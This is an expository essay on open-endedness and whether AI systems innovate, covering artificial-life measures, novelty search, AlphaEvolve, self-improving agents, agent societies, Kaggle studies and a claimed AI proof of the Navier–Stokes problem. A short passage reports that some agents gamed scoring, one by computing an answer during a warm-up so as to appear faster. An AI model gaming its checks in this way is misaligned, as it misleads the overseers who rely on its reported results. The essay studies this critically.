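Being able to invent is also different from inventing. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by the sequence of artifacts a system actually produces. A machine capable of endless discovery would not meet that definition if its owners used it only to answer questions about tax law.

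The choice of observer also causes a difficulty. Hughes and colleagues conclude that superhuman AI must produce things that are novel and learnable for people. But they note that an average Go player eventually stops learning from a superhuman program because its style becomes too strange. If the same happened to all of humanity in every field, the AI would be superhuman but not open-ended for any human observer. So their argument is more convincing as advice to build only systems that people can still learn from than as proof that no other kind of superhuman AI is possible.

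Hughes and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on definitions. Written records seldom include the failed attempts and changes of plan behind an invention, so a model trained only on these records gets few examples of the process it is supposed to learn. They expect that the fastest route to superhuman AI will be a system that forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results. In 2024 they predicted that progress from training models on collected data alone would soon level off. Models have improved greatly since then, but developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so this progress doesn't cleanly test the prediction.

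### Who has to find it new?

Hughes and colleagues use a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how open-endedness depends on the observer. The system is open-ended for an engineering student, who finds the designs surprising and can learn the principles behind them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which could understand them easily but might find none of them new.

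Although open-endedness depends on the observer, researchers can measure it once they fix who the observer is. They could ask a panel of chemists to predict the drug laboratory's next results after reading one year of its papers, and again after reading five. They would have to choose the loss, which scores the predictions, before knowing anything about the laboratory. Otherwise, as Hughes and colleagues point out, an observer could ignore the system's work and find their own inventions interesting instead.

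Hughes and colleagues suggest that different observers would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended if their predictions gradually approached those of Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction considers every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones. However, no computer can carry it out exactly, and a chemist's predictions may never come close to it, even over a forty-year career.

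*Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) builds an observer's limits into its measure of creativity. One program, the Creator, produces something, and another, the Appraiser, tries to model it, practises for a while and tries again. The Creator's reward is the fall in the Appraiser's error. If the error falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. The error for random noise might stay at 0.9, giving a reward of zero, while the error for something familiar might start at 0.1, leaving almost no room for improvement. The measure favours ideas that an observer can learn quickly, so it could undervalue a theory that takes years to understand.

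Suppose the drug laboratory's system produces one cure after another, but nobody can follow the chemistry. Chemists trying to predict the next molecule's structure might never improve, so the series would not be open-ended for them, while doctors trying to predict which patients will recover might improve steadily. Patients would take the drugs in either case, much as the Yandruwandha prepared nardoo safely without knowing about vitamins.

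The cures would still be innovations if they worked and something built on them, which could be another AI system. Hughes and colleagues note that an AI with a better memory than people might keep finding its own work novel and learnable after people had lost track of it. Research would then continue, but people could no longer judge where it was going. Hughes and colleagues therefore think human observers should take priority when safety is at stake.

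Even novelty that people can learn from may be worthless. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems, and one exploring all proteins might produce useless ones. Their definition excludes such results only if the observer's loss gives them no weight. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds in which programs reproduce and evolve, have tried to measure which new things survive.

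### Measuring evolution in simulated worlds

In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced a set of measures called evolutionary activity statistics. Bedau, Snyder and Packard used them in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998) to compare a simulated world with the fossil record. The researcher first decides what to count as a component, such as a gene, a complete set of genes or a species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. If three components have survived for 10, 20 and 90 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 120 and the mean activity is 40. When a component dies out, its count no longer contributes.

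Some components survive by luck, so researchers run a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. It has the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but which individuals reproduce and die is random. A component counts as an adaptation only once it has lasted longer than it would be likely to by chance. New activity measures how much of the total comes from components that have just passed this threshold.

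Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes:

- **Class 1:** no adaptive activity beyond what chance produces
- **Class 2:** new adaptations keep appearing, but total activity stays within limits
- **Class 3:** new adaptations keep appearing, and total activity grows without limit

Their simulated world was Echo, created by the computer scientist John Holland, in which agents fight, trade and mate. When the mutation rate was close to zero, almost nothing new appeared, and when it was close to one, children were too different from their parents to inherit anything useful. Echo was in class 1 in both cases. It reached class 2 when mutation was moderate, interactions were frequent and agents needed fairly large amounts of resources to stay alive, but it never reached class 3.

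Bedau and colleagues studied the fossil record using two data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. Over more than 500 million years, new families kept appearing and diversity showed no sign of levelling off, despite several mass extinctions. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, had already compared the fossil record with two other simulated worlds, Evita and Bugs, and neither world showed the same growth.

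These comparisons aren't entirely fair. There is no neutral shadow of life on Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. And 500 million years of growth can't show that growth has no limit.

The first artificial system to pass the test was Geb, which Channon described in 2006 in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*. Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. The agents have small neural networks that evolve, and they can move, reproduce and kill each other. Only these interactions determine which agents survive. After Geb passed, Channon looked for faults in the test. He changed the way the test allows for chance, and Geb passed the revised version too.

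Few people would consider 400 agents on a grid as inventive as life on Earth. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues argued in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019) that a system can get into the top class of open-ended systems relatively easily without doing what researchers hoped for. One reason is that a component can score well by staying the same. For example, a simulated crocodile that never evolved would add a point to its counter at every step.

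Most systems still fail tests of open-endedness. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a simulated world of predators and prey 20 times, for two million steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. After they subtracted the activity of the neutral shadow, no run passed, and there was almost no new activity. They judged the curves by eye, and the components they counted were individual gene values, such as a speed of 3. They acknowledge that the system might do better if they counted species instead.

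Dolson and colleagues think it's more useful to ask how open-ended a system is than whether it is open-ended. They count only components whose descendants survive for a chosen number of generations, then take four separate measurements. They tested these measurements on two systems. In NK landscapes, strings of 20 zeros and ones evolve, and the value of each position depends partly on three others. In Avida, small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space.

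| Measure | What it counts | NK landscapes | Avida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Surviving components that were absent from the last snapshot | Close to zero in the basic version | Always a little |
| Novelty | Surviving components never recorded before | Almost none by the end, unless mutation was high | Declined slowly |
| Complexity | The largest number of useful positions in any genome | Usually reached the maximum of 20 and stopped | Kept rising only when programs earned rewards for logic tasks |
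| Ecology | How many types coexist, and how evenly | High only when similar strings were penalised | Low throughout |

The ecology score is the Shannon entropy of the population, which is highest when all types are equally common. Four equally common types score 2 bits. If one of the four makes up 97% of the population and the others 1% each, the score falls to about 0.24 bits.

Separate measurements can reveal what a single score would hide. When Dolson and colleagues penalised similar strings in the NK landscape, the population kept changing, but mostly by returning to strings it had already produced. Similarly, a laboratory that reported only how often it changed its research topic could look busy even if it mostly returned to old topics.

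Dolson and colleagues also recommend fitting mathematical curves to the data instead of judging by eye whether growth has stopped. Researchers did this in an experiment on 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria. After more than 60,000 generations, the curve that best described the bacteria's fitness had no upper limit, although the absence of a limit is an extrapolation from the data.

Activity statistics improve on the definition based on surprise because a component can prove useful even if nobody understands it. They also differ from functional information, which measures how rare a working design is but not how long it lasts. Their main weakness is that someone has to choose the components in advance. An engineer who listed the parts of machines in 1850 would have left out software. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of AI agents, makes the same objection to most definitions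 of open-endedness, because the important novelty may be of a kind nobody thought to measure.

### When a goal gets in the way

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that aiming directly at an ambitious goal can prevent people and machines from reaching it. The intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones, often don't resemble the final result, so a search that rewards only what looks closer to the goal will reject some of the steps it needs.

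Their clearest example is a robot in a maze. If the robot earns a reward for getting closer to the exit, it may go straight into a dead end beside it, even though the correct path first leads away. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they rewarded simulated robots only for ending up somewhere that earlier robots had not. In the harder of two mazes, this "novelty search" found the way out in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded getting closer to the exit succeeded in 3.

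Technology also has stepping stones that nobody would have recognised in advance. Early electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the first tubes were not trying to build a computer. If a government in 1850 had wanted computers and funded only work that resembled them, it would have paid for geared machines and missed the research that led to vacuum tubes.

POET, one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, uses this effect. It evolves simulated agents together with the terrains they have to cross, and occasionally moves an agent to a different terrain. Some agents that had developed on other terrains could cross ones that direct training could not solve. But people designed the range of possible terrains, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross them all.

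Novelty search usually failed as well when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, because the robots could find endless new places outside. Most large searches resemble the open maze. A laboratory that made any molecule nobody had made before would never run out, and nearly all of its molecules would be useless. Lehman and Stanley therefore recommend following what is interesting as well as new, which requires someone to decide what is interesting. Even in the maze, they had chosen to compare robots by where they finished rather than by their speed or route.

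Fixed goals also work very well in some cases. AlphaGo's only goal was to win, and programs in Avida became more complex when people rewarded them for performing logic tasks. One explanation for AlphaGo's success is that it played against itself. Its opponent improved as it did, so it kept needing better strategies to win, even though the goal stayed the same.

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) treats evolution as proof that reusing and recombining parts can sustain novelty over long periods without a fixed short-term target. Even if reproduction counts as a fixed target, the features that help an animal reproduce depend on its predators, prey and rivals, which also evolve.

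An experiment that Channon cites supports this explanation. Stout and Spector tried to make simple, unlifelike systems pass the test for unbounded evolution, and failed. When the rule for success was simple, the systems could either keep producing innovations or keep the ones they had, but not both. They concluded that the rule would have to change constantly while older adaptations stayed useful.

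Lehman and Stanley's argument is therefore strongest when a goal is distant and the score rewards a superficial resemblance to it, and much weaker when the route is already clear. A drug laboratory that knows which protein to block can reasonably judge each molecule by how well it blocks that protein. But if nobody knows what causes the disease, funding only projects with a candidate drug could exclude the research that would find the cause.

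### One without the other

Biological evolution can innovate without general intelligence, given enormous populations and a great deal of time, but nobody can set it a specific task, such as producing a better wing by a given date. It would score zero on any benchmark because it has no way to take questions as input.

The opposite case is still hypothetical in its general form. The drug laboratory's system would answer every question better than the best chemist, but do nothing until someone asked another. Its scores would be the same whether the chemists asked about a new class of antibiotic or the colour of a pill. It would have complete task superiority but start nothing new, so the people asking the questions would still set the direction of research.

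Chemists could tell an AI system to find something worth inventing, and a sufficiently capable one might do it very well. If the chemists then decided which of its projects to continue, this would be delegated innovation. If they let it choose for itself for ten years, they couldn't decide in advance how to score its work, because they wouldn't know what it was going to attempt. A system that starts nothing may be unable to choose its own projects, or it may never have had permission to, and we can't tell which from its scores on set tasks.

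Innovation also depends on the innovator's surroundings. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* points out that every physical system is finite, so none can produce unlimited novelty without outside input. Human scientists get that input from one another and from experiments with unexpected results. A moderately capable AI system with a working laboratory might therefore keep making discoveries long after a more intelligent one with only a library had stopped.

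## Do AI systems keep innovating when left to run?

Most of the simulated worlds that researchers have tested for open-endedness stopped producing anything new, but their agents were very simple. Language models start with much of recorded human knowledge, so systems that use them to generate ideas might keep innovating for longer. Several such systems have now run for hours or days without people choosing the individual changes.

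### Propose, score, keep

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a design that many others share:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple program that solves it badly, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that scores solutions.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
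3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. An archive keeps the programs that work and score well, and the cycle returns to step 2.

These steps supply variation, selection and retention, and only the first needs a person. Besides the highest-scoring programs, the archive can hold separate populations, or the best program of each length, so that an odd but promising program is kept long enough to be improved.

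People decide much of the setup before the cycle starts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists the instructions, the first program and the evaluator as things people provide. People also choose the language model. AlphaEvolve doesn't retrain the model on the problem, so any progress is stored in the archive rather than in the model.

Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In the drug laboratory, bleach would get a top score if the evaluator measured only how well a substance killed the bacterium.

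### What AlphaEvolve and its successors found

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres.

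AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for this case, from 1969, needed 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because programmers can divide a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then divide each block the same way, repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of division give about 10% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method on 38 and beat it on 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

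Google also uses some of AlphaEvolve's results. A scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity on average, and a faster way of dividing up matrix multiplication cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster training is a small example of the self-improvement Good described, though a single gain of 1% doesn't show that more will follow.

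A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported a 30% reduction in one type of DNA sequencing error, and improvements to data storage that took two days to develop instead of months. Outsiders can check the mathematical results by counting spheres or multiplications, but they can't check most of the commercial ones.

Later systems changed different parts of the cycle. AlphaEvolve normally generates each new program with a single request to the model. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses an agent that can run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) changes the kind of program the model writes and builds in an older search method that alternates small improvements with random jumps. With light human adjustments, it matched or beat commercial optimisation software on several geometry problems.

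*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) removes the archive and keeps only the current best program. It claims ten records for packing circles, for a total of $28. If the records stand, a capable language model and a reliable evaluator may matter more than an elaborate archive, at least for problems of this kind. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so Google's models aren't essential either.

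These are real innovations, and AI did most of the inventing, so they count as delegated innovation within a narrow field. But however long the circle-packing system runs, it will not move on to another field such as medicine, and it cannot improve on its result once it finds the best possible packing.

### Improving the inventor

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the same cycle to the agent that writes the code. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for most software, so the newer system tests its changes instead. An agent from the archive edits its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The archive keeps working versions, including some that aren't the best, so the system can explore several lines of descent at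 once.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues reported that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive or without self-modification improved less. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, the language model inside the agent stayed frozen, so the gains came from better tools and working methods.

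An agent with a high score won't necessarily have good descendants, meaning the edited copies that come from it. Suppose one agent scores 40% but its descendants never do better, while another scores 35% and has descendants that reach 50%. Choosing by score would favour the first. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine deals with this by judging an agent on the performance of all its descendants.

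*Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit another part that was fixed in the original system, the handcrafted procedure that determined what kind of improvement each agent attempted. It also extends the method beyond programming. The paper claims the potential for open-ended self-improvement on any computable task, but agents still need some way to tell whether an edit to the procedure was an improvement.

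In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment to test how far such improvements carry over to other work. They had one model rewrite another's harness over four rounds, using three software tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on similar ones, but showed no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

### A society of agents

The simulation in *TerraLingua* comes closer to autonomous innovation, because its agents are given no problem to solve. Twenty of them start on a grid of 2,500 squares where food is scarce. Each agent is controlled by a language model and can move, talk, give or steal energy, and reproduce. Every agent dies within 100 steps, but it can leave behind notes that others can read, edit or destroy.

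Another set of language models read the records without influencing the simulation. They scored each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all earlier notes in the same run and traced which notes drew on which. In the standard version, the longest chain of notes, each drawing on the one before, averaged 175 notes. One group of related notes began with first meetings between agents, moved on to ideas for joint projects, and eventually included formal rules for sharing energy. The chains stayed short when agents could write notes but not read them.

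Knowledge therefore accumulated, but it may not have been very useful. Populations that couldn't read notes lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard version. *TerraLingua* suggests that agents made better decisions when they had less to read, though with only five runs of each version, the difference could also be chance. Either way, an innovation has to be useful as well as survive, and these results don't show that the notes helped populations last longer.

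Most notes scored zero for novelty, and only 0.21% scored above 4.2. A high score could mean little. For example, "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 when it appeared among the first notes in its run. Greetings and lists of food soon became repetitive. Late in one run, some agents issued commands, others replied with manifestos for freedom, and then the commands resumed.

Growth also stopped when populations died out, which often happened before the limit of 3,000 steps. Telling the agents to be creative made this worse. They wrote nearly twice as many notes each, neglected food and reproduction, and lasted 108 steps on average. The notes were only text, so an agent could describe a granary but couldn't build one, and no invention could change what was physically possible.

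### Are the agents' solutions new?

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared agents with people who had worked on the same problems. The problems came from ten past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build programs that make accurate predictions from data. The agents ran on GPT-5 or on Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Each run was limited to eight hours and ten attempts, and an attempt ended only when the agent's program produced a valid score.

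Bhushan and colleagues measured two kinds of novelty, following the philosopher Margaret Boden. The first was novelty compared with the agent's own earlier attempts, and the second was novelty compared with public human solutions, of which each competition had between 877 and 3,747. GPT-5 scored novelty from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). For the first kind, its scores on 300 attempts had a correlation of 0.73 with those of human judges.

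They measured usefulness separately:

Impact = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Here S is the solution's score, S₀ is the score of the sample entry that Kaggle provides, and S₁ is the best human score. If the sample entry is 50% accurate and the best human entry is 90% accurate, a solution that is 80% accurate has an impact of 0.75.

The table shows average novelty compared with the public human solutions.

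| Solutions | Novelty (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.80 to 0.84, depending on the harness |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel as the gold medallists', but only 17 of its 80 runs reached medal standard. Larger gains in novelty between attempts didn't bring larger gains in impact, for agents or people. The last row shows that a program can earn a high novelty score by solving the wrong problem. Bhushan and colleagues treated that score as a ceiling and took GPT-5's lower score as evidence that its novelty was relevant to the task.

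They also examined 92 attempts that were very novel but performed badly. In 87% of these cases the agent kept refining the same idea, and the typical gain in impact was zero. One agent, assigned to recognise cassava leaf diseases, found an unusual approach by its fourth attempt. It kept adjusting that approach until the end of the run and got the same accuracy six times in a row.

Li and colleagues gave seven models from 2026 a set of 36 engineering tasks, such as making software run faster or training a better model. Each task came with a working but poor program, an automatic score and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Every model tried every task three times, which cost about $100,000. They then took each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories.

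The largest category contained 111 solutions that combined several established techniques. Li and colleagues checked by hand every solution that the model had called novel and accepted only three. One predicted the next frame of a video by estimating motion, shifting the current frame to match, and correcting the errors. All three used familiar components in a way that would not follow from standard approaches.

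Another 16 solutions exploited weaknesses in the scoring. In a related experiment, a model had to speed up a calculation. It worked out the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timer started, without making the calculation any faster.

Three is probably an undercount. Li and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of every three attempts, so a novel idea that performed badly would have been dropped. Their manual check also couldn't find new ideas that the model had missed, only reject false claims of novelty.

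One study found novelty common and the other found it rare, but the findings are compatible because agents can try many unusual approaches and still get their best results from familiar ones. Bhushan and colleagues measured how far a typical attempt was from other people's entries, while Li and colleagues asked whether the best attempts went beyond established methods.

### Why do they stall?

One possible reason AI systems stop improving is a fixed evaluator, meaning that their tasks and feedback don't change. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can limit how far an agent improves. It describes systems whose tasks adapt to the agents, and a further stage in which the system revises its own rules for changing. Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of identical agents equal computing budgets and changing the tasks for only one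 group. Both groups would then attempt problems neither had seen, because a system that sets its own tests could make them easier. If only the group with changing tasks kept improving, the fixed evaluator was the limit. But a fixed evaluator can't explain the cassava run, where a more accurate program would still have earned a higher score.

Models might also stay too close to their training data. The 111 solutions that stacked established techniques fit this explanation, but GPT-5's solutions became less similar to the human ones as its runs went on. Neither result settles the matter, because an approach unusual on Kaggle may come from a textbook the model has read. A cleaner test would train a model only on text from before a known invention, then give it the problem and equipment the inventors had. Researchers could also compare a frozen model with one that keeps training on the problem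 during the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this continued training with AlphaEvolve's approach.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of memory directly by restarting the agent about halfway through a run and erasing its notes, its conversation and the comments in its code, but leaving the current solution in place. They compared the next solution it wrote with the one it wrote when it kept its memory. Keeping the memory raised the scores of six of the seven models by 0.04 to 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. But memory also misled one model, which had learned on one task that storing earlier answers saves time and then spent six rounds trying this on a task where almost every input was different.

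More memory isn't always better. In *TerraLingua*, agents that could see their last 20 steps died out sooner and wrote fewer notes than agents that could see only their last step. The erasure experiment measured only the next version, so it can't show whether memory prevents a stall. To find out, researchers would need to run agents with no record, a full record and a selective record until each stopped improving, then compare how far they got.

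The runs may have been too short. Ten attempts or 12 hours is very little compared with a research career, and a plateau after six attempts might end at the fiftieth. Researchers could compare one run of 1,000 attempts with 100 separate runs of ten. If the long run found better solutions, the agent was building on its earlier work rather than just getting more chances to be lucky.

Extra time may not help an agent that never reconsiders its approach. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten harness prompted the agent after every five saved versions to consider whether it was stuck and should try a larger change. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, a faster programming language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The model could already program in C, so the stall came at least partly from how it searched for solutions.

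### People recombine too

Most human research also adapts or combines existing ideas. Arthur argued that all technology does, and *TerraLingua* compares its agents' many unoriginal notes with human culture, which also relies on small refinements. A low rate of novelty therefore shows that agents are worse than people only if people do better on the same measure.

Bhushan and colleagues' study has a human baseline, which partly supports this reply. Even gold medallists averaged only 0.74 out of 4, so winning work was mostly close to what others had tried. But the comparison between medallists and agents is uneven. The medallists submitted their solutions after the competitions ended, when they could study the other entries, which probably made their work less novel. They were also selected for success, while the agents' average includes their failures. A fairer comparison would give people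 of known skill the same eight hours and ten attempts, with no access to other entries, and count all their solutions.

All 252 solutions that Li and colleagues counted came from AI systems, so nobody knows whether a 1.2% rate of novel approaches is low compared with humans. Researchers could sort the expert-written reference solution for each of the 36 tasks into the same eight categories. But at the agents' rate, 36 solutions would contain fewer than one novel approach on average, so finding none would prove little. A useful comparison would need several hundred human solutions.

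## Can AI find new questions and theories as well as answers?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Solving such a problem is much stronger evidence of originality than writing a faster program or doing well on Kaggle, but people had posed the problem long before. Science also involves asking new questions and proposing new theories unprompted, and researchers have begun to test whether AI can do this.

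### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to moving fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous matter rather than as molecules, so a mathematician can ask whether some point in the fluid might reach infinite speed. If one did, the equations would no longer describe a real fluid, because no real fluid can move infinitely fast.

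For a fluid of constant density, in units that make its viscosity 1, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − Δu + ∇p = f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, and Δu describes how viscosity, or internal friction, smooths the motion. The second equation means the fluid keeps the same volume as it moves.

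In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose this as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A solver can prove either that a smooth flow always stays smooth or that it can break down. A proof of breakdown may use an outside force, but the force has to be smooth, without jumps or infinite values, because an infinitely strong force could easily produce infinite speed.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a proof that the flow can break down. The fluid starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and it forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite. The scaling given by Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explains how both can be true. When the time left before the breakdown falls by a factor of 100, the core of the vortex becomes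 about ten times narrower, ten times shorter and ten times faster. Its volume falls by a factor of 1,000 and the square of its speed rises by a factor of 100, so it holds about a tenth of the energy it had before. (The true figures differ slightly, because the vortex also becomes more elongated.)

The proof builds this flow in three stages:

1. It starts with a shrinking vortex that almost obeys the equations. To obey them exactly, the fluid in a ring around the core would need an extra push that grows without limit.
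2. It adds small, rapidly oscillating flows, called pulses, to that ring. A pulse's velocity averages out to zero, but the momentum it transfers depends on products of velocities, which don't average out. (The average of cos x over a full cycle is 0, but the average of cos² x is ½.) The pulses can therefore supply the missing push.
3. The pulses introduce smaller errors, so the proof adds corrections, then corrections to those, and so on. The outside force that remains is smooth right up to the breakdown.

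The vortex also controls the pulses. Its uneven rotation first makes each pulse grow, and then viscosity damps it.

### How the agents worked

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

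They also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a breakdown that happens without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.

Staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that succeeded had received ideas this way. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130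 billion tokens (units of text), which would cost between $6 million and $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

OpenAI's account and the reporting on it suggest the following division of labour:

| Part of the work | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Mathematicians posed it, and OpenAI's staff decided to attack it | No reported part |
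| Earlier mathematics | Decades of research on fluid equations | The Euler result |
| Directing the search | Assigned the versions, moved agents between problems, passed ideas between groups | Divided the work within groups, and Codex picked out useful ideas |
| Finding the proof | No reported part | Found the construction and wrote it up in 166 pages |
| Checking | Mathematicians are still reading the text | GPT-6 Astra produced a version that a computer could check, in 17 hours |

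The earlier mathematics was probably the largest human contribution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had made a version of the Euler equations break down. They stacked infinitely many layers of flow, each harmless on its own, but the outside force they needed was too rough to qualify for the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, called the two men the heroes of the story.

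However, OpenAI's proof did more than complete their method. In their method, the flow built so far amplifies the next, finer layer, whereas in OpenAI's proof, the pulses supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. Lei and Ren point out that mathematicians had long used oscillations to produce a desired average force, in a technique called convex integration. But in the constructions Lei and Ren compare, mathematicians had not let the background flow determine how the oscillations grow and decay in this way.

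The agents may even have found new questions. The prize problem doesn't mention vortices or pulses. Pulses can supply only certain kinds of push, so the proof has to establish which kinds, and then construct a vortex that lacks only those. OpenAI doesn't report that its staff suggested this approach. If they didn't, the agents came up with these questions themselves, though only to answer one that people had given them.

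### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with help from Claude and Codex. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They wanted to improve the write-up, but published on 7 September after learning that OpenAI knew of their progress. OpenAI announced its own result about 12 hours later.

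Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's researchers or agents knew more about his approach than the company has admitted. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He said he had asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. He also told NPR that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival.

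OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before publication. It says it can't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that the methods for Navier–Stokes were similar but that the Euler proofs were quite different, according to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. Similarity is ambiguous evidence, because both teams could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Outsiders would need the training data and the agents' messages to settle the matter.

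Even the rumour was of some use, because it gave OpenAI's staff reason to believe that someone had just solved a famous problem. A mathematician who starts on such a problem usually doesn't know whether it will take a week or outlast their career, so the rumour made spending millions of dollars on the search more sensible.

### A correct proof that taught little

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean accepted OpenAI's formal version, and mathematicians generally believe the result. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they wanted to prove.

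They also have to check that the formal proof matches the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed how the two can differ. They gave Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct factors, and Lean accepted its version, although the original proof was wrong.

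Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. To control one function, the written proof needs bounds on four more derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The two versions also use different arguments to limit the effect of pressure. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, which would mean that no computer has checked the one mathematicians have been studying.

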